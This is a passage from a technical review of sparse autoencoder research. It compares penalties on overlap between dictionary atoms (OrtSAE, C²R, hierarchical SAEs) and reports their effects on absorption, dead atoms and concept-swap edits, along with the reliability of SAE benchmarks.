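The bound describes an edit's side effects, which two other measures capture more closely than how reliably the name appears. Text agreement is the share of the original answer that remains, in the same order, in the edited answer. Feature change compares how often each atom is active in the two answers, and is 0 if nothing changes. The table shows both measures without a penalty and with the strongest penalty.

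| Swapped concept | Examples | New concept appears | Text agreement | Feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 3,960 | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 320 | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Locations | 140 | 60.0% → 56.4% | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

Most differences favour the penalty, but several are small. For locations, the new concept appeared slightly less often, possibly because a correct answer rarely needs to mention the story's location. The results for the two weaker penalties are harder to reconcile with the theory. For first names, both reduced overlap, but text agreement fell to 0.746 and 0.730 and feature change rose to 0.254 and 0.235, so side effects did not fall steadily with overlap.

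The improvement at the strongest penalty may have other causes. That model used only about two thirds as many atoms as the one without a penalty, which could by itself make the atoms in two answers more alike. Miller and colleagues also trained only one SAE per penalty, so their error bars reflect the choice of test examples, not variation between training runs.

A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 1B makes chance a less likely explanation. It used a different SAE, with 14,336 atoms, placed three quarters of the way through the model. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

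Adaptation limits what these results show about the original models. The encoder and attention matrices could learn new readouts while the decoder stayed fixed, so the dictionary describes a model that was trained to fit it. The steady GSM8K scores also do not refute the idea that interference between related features is helpful, because the new readouts may have replaced whatever the interference contributed, and word problems use only a small part of what a language model represents. Changing a name leaves the arithmetic unchanged, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the edits did not have to carry through a long calculation.

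### Penalising only the closest atoms

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and try to prevent two faults of SAEs. In absorption, a specific atom keeps a general one from activating. In composition, a single atom represents a combination such as "red square". In both cases one atom contains part of another's direction, so the two overlap strongly.

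The penalty is the mean squared overlap between each atom and its closest neighbour. Comparing every pair of the 65,536 atoms would take about 2.1 billion inner products, so the method shuffles the atoms at each step, divides them into eight groups of 8,192 and searches only within each group. This takes an eighth of the computation, and because the group size is fixed, the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Two close atoms land in the same group about once in eight shuffles. Applying the penalty only at every fifth step, at five times the strength, worked about equally well and lengthened training by 11%. With 64 smaller groups the increase was only 4%, but close atoms shared a group less often and the remaining overlap was higher.

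This penalty uses the signed overlap, so it does not penalize antipodal pairs, which some SAEs need to represent the two ends of a scale. The penalty in the Gemma experiment squares every inner product, so it would push such pairs toward orthogonality.

The following results are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 active atoms. Matryoshka SAEs have no overlap penalty.

| SAE | Average overlap with closest atom | Variance explained | Absorption rate |
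|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.843 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.836 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.811 | 0.015 |

For random vectors of this size, the average overlap with the closest atom is about 0.09. OrtSAE therefore removes most, but not all, of the overlap above the random level. It is only slightly less accurate than BatchTopK. In layer 12, replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312 for BatchTopK and to 2.5319 for OrtSAE. Absorption fell by 65% in that layer.

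In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained OrtSAE on layer 12 with 100 active atoms and five random seeds. The absorption rate was 0.082, compared with 0.191 for BatchTopK, and the 95% intervals were far apart. Splitting, measured by how many atoms the SAE needs for one concept, fell from 1.10 to 1.06, a change within the uncertainty. In Llama-3-8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.098. In Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.01 even without a penalty, so there was little absorption to reduce.

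Less absorption is good evidence that the penalty changes when atoms are active, because the absorption test does not measure overlap. But overlap cannot fully explain absorption, since Matryoshka SAEs had much less of it than OrtSAE even though their atoms were closer together.

The evidence on composition is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues trained a second SAE to rebuild the atoms of the first from a smaller dictionary. The second SAE explained 0.06 less of the variance for OrtSAE, which they interpret as a sign that OrtSAE's features are more elementary. But random vectors would also be hard to rebuild from shared parts.

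They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had an overlap below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom, compared with 1.5% for the BatchTopK comparison. A random vector would usually have overlaps this low too, so some of the new atoms may be useless. In the replication by Jin and colleagues, 4.6% of OrtSAE's atoms were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

Individual examples are more persuasive. In one, a BatchTopK atom that responded only to the word "Queen" was nearly a sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

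### Whether the new dictionary is more useful

Korznikov and colleagues report a 6% improvement in spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and then switch off the atoms most associated with gender. The score measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that this test should not be used to compare SAEs. With some settings, scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, scores could be negatively correlated with the quality of the dictionary. Scores also varied when researchers repeated the test on the same SAE. To be distinguishable, scores from single runs had to differ by at least 0.031 when researchers switched off ten atoms, and by at least 0.086 when they switched off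 500. OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 in layer 20 of Gemma was smaller than both thresholds.

RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes one fact but not others, comes closer to measuring side effects. Chanin found its overall score so repeatable that differences as small as 0.004 are reliable for a given SAE. OrtSAE scored about the same as BatchTopK, although its closest overlaps were 2.7 times smaller. So in an unmodified model, greatly reducing overlap did not noticeably isolate edits better. The improvement Miller and colleagues found may therefore depend on adapting the model, or on the kind of edit.

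A more direct test would keep the model and the dictionary fixed and compare crowded atoms with isolated ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes suitable measures of crowding: an atom's largest overlap with any other, its average overlap with its 50 nearest neighbours, and the correlation between its activity and that of the atoms most often active with it. To measure side effects, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds an atom at strength 1 at the last token and records the changes in the next-token scores and in a fixed set of features in a later layer.

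Such a test has to separate the effects of overlap from those of co-activation. Adding the "December" feature may activate "Christmas" in a later layer because the model has learned that the two often occur together. This side effect would remain even if their directions were perpendicular.

### When a penalty distorts related features

A penalty on overlap between atoms applies equally whether the overlap comes from a fault in the SAE or from overlap between the network's own features. For example, if two features overlap by 0.8, two perpendicular atoms placed symmetrically around them still reconstruct them perfectly, but a text with only one of the features activates both atoms, at 0.89 and 0.45 times the feature's strength. Neither atom indicates which feature is present, even though μ is 0.

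Something similar can happen to the circle of months. Neighbouring months overlap so strongly that 12 separate atoms would incur a large penalty. Four atoms, 90° apart, can reconstruct every point on the circle with at most two active at a time. This four-atom dictionary is tidier for someone who regards the circle as a single feature, but worse for someone looking for an atom that means "March". If features that occur together help to reconstruct each other, as Prieto and colleagues argue, the dictionary should also describe their overlap.

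A uniform penalty poses an additional risk to rare features, because it acts on their atoms as strongly as on those of common features, while reconstruction seldom corrects them. Jin and colleagues argue that this can push a rare feature's atom away from a correct direction before it has settled. Their method, C²R, multiplies each squared overlap by a measure of how active the two atoms are, which weakens the penalty on rare atoms. Only 0.9% of C²R's atoms were dead, and its absorption rate of 0.066 was at least as good as OrtSAE's. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may still suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

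C²R also shows that overlaps between the closest features can fall below the random value of 0.09. In layer 12, doubling the penalty lowered the average of these overlaps from 0.099 to 0.078, but the model's predictions from reconstructed activations deviated about 29% more from its original predictions. In layer 20, the weaker penalty reached 0.078 without a measurable loss. The harm from extra separation evidently depends on the layer, and neither result implies that the network itself spreads its features that well.

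Other methods restrict the penalty to cases where overlap is more likely to be a fault. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) arranges specific atoms under general ones and penalises only the general ones. The penalty pushes each general atom's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. This targets interference while allowing the decoder directions to overlap. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of dead atoms.

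The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects atoms by matching pursuit and uses no orthogonality penalty. Each new atom has to account for part of the activation that earlier atoms left unexplained, so a general atom and a specific one can represent different parts of it even if the dictionary as a whole is coherent.

### Penalising overlap inside the network

One could instead add a penalty while training the language model itself. Part of the motivation is robustness. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have linked interference to adversarial vulnerability.

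*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) discusses a penalty on correlations between neurons, which needs no list of features. Uncorrelated neurons can still respond to several features, although the paper equates them with monosemantic ones. For example, if the values of the three colours in a plane vary independently and by the same amount, the two neurons are exactly uncorrelated, even though there are more features than neurons and every pair of feature directions has an overlap of −1/2. Under the same conditions, any tight frame of feature directions gives uncorrelated neurons. Decorrelating neurons can therefore spread features more evenly over the dimensions, but it does not remove their overlap.

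Penalizing the feature directions themselves would require knowing them during training. An SAE could estimate them, but it would have to be updated as the model learns and its features change. The model could also learn to satisfy the penalty by moving information into parts of the activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Miller and colleagues avoid this by sending everything through the SAE, but its limit of 20 active atoms is a severe restriction for a model that has to handle more than word problems.
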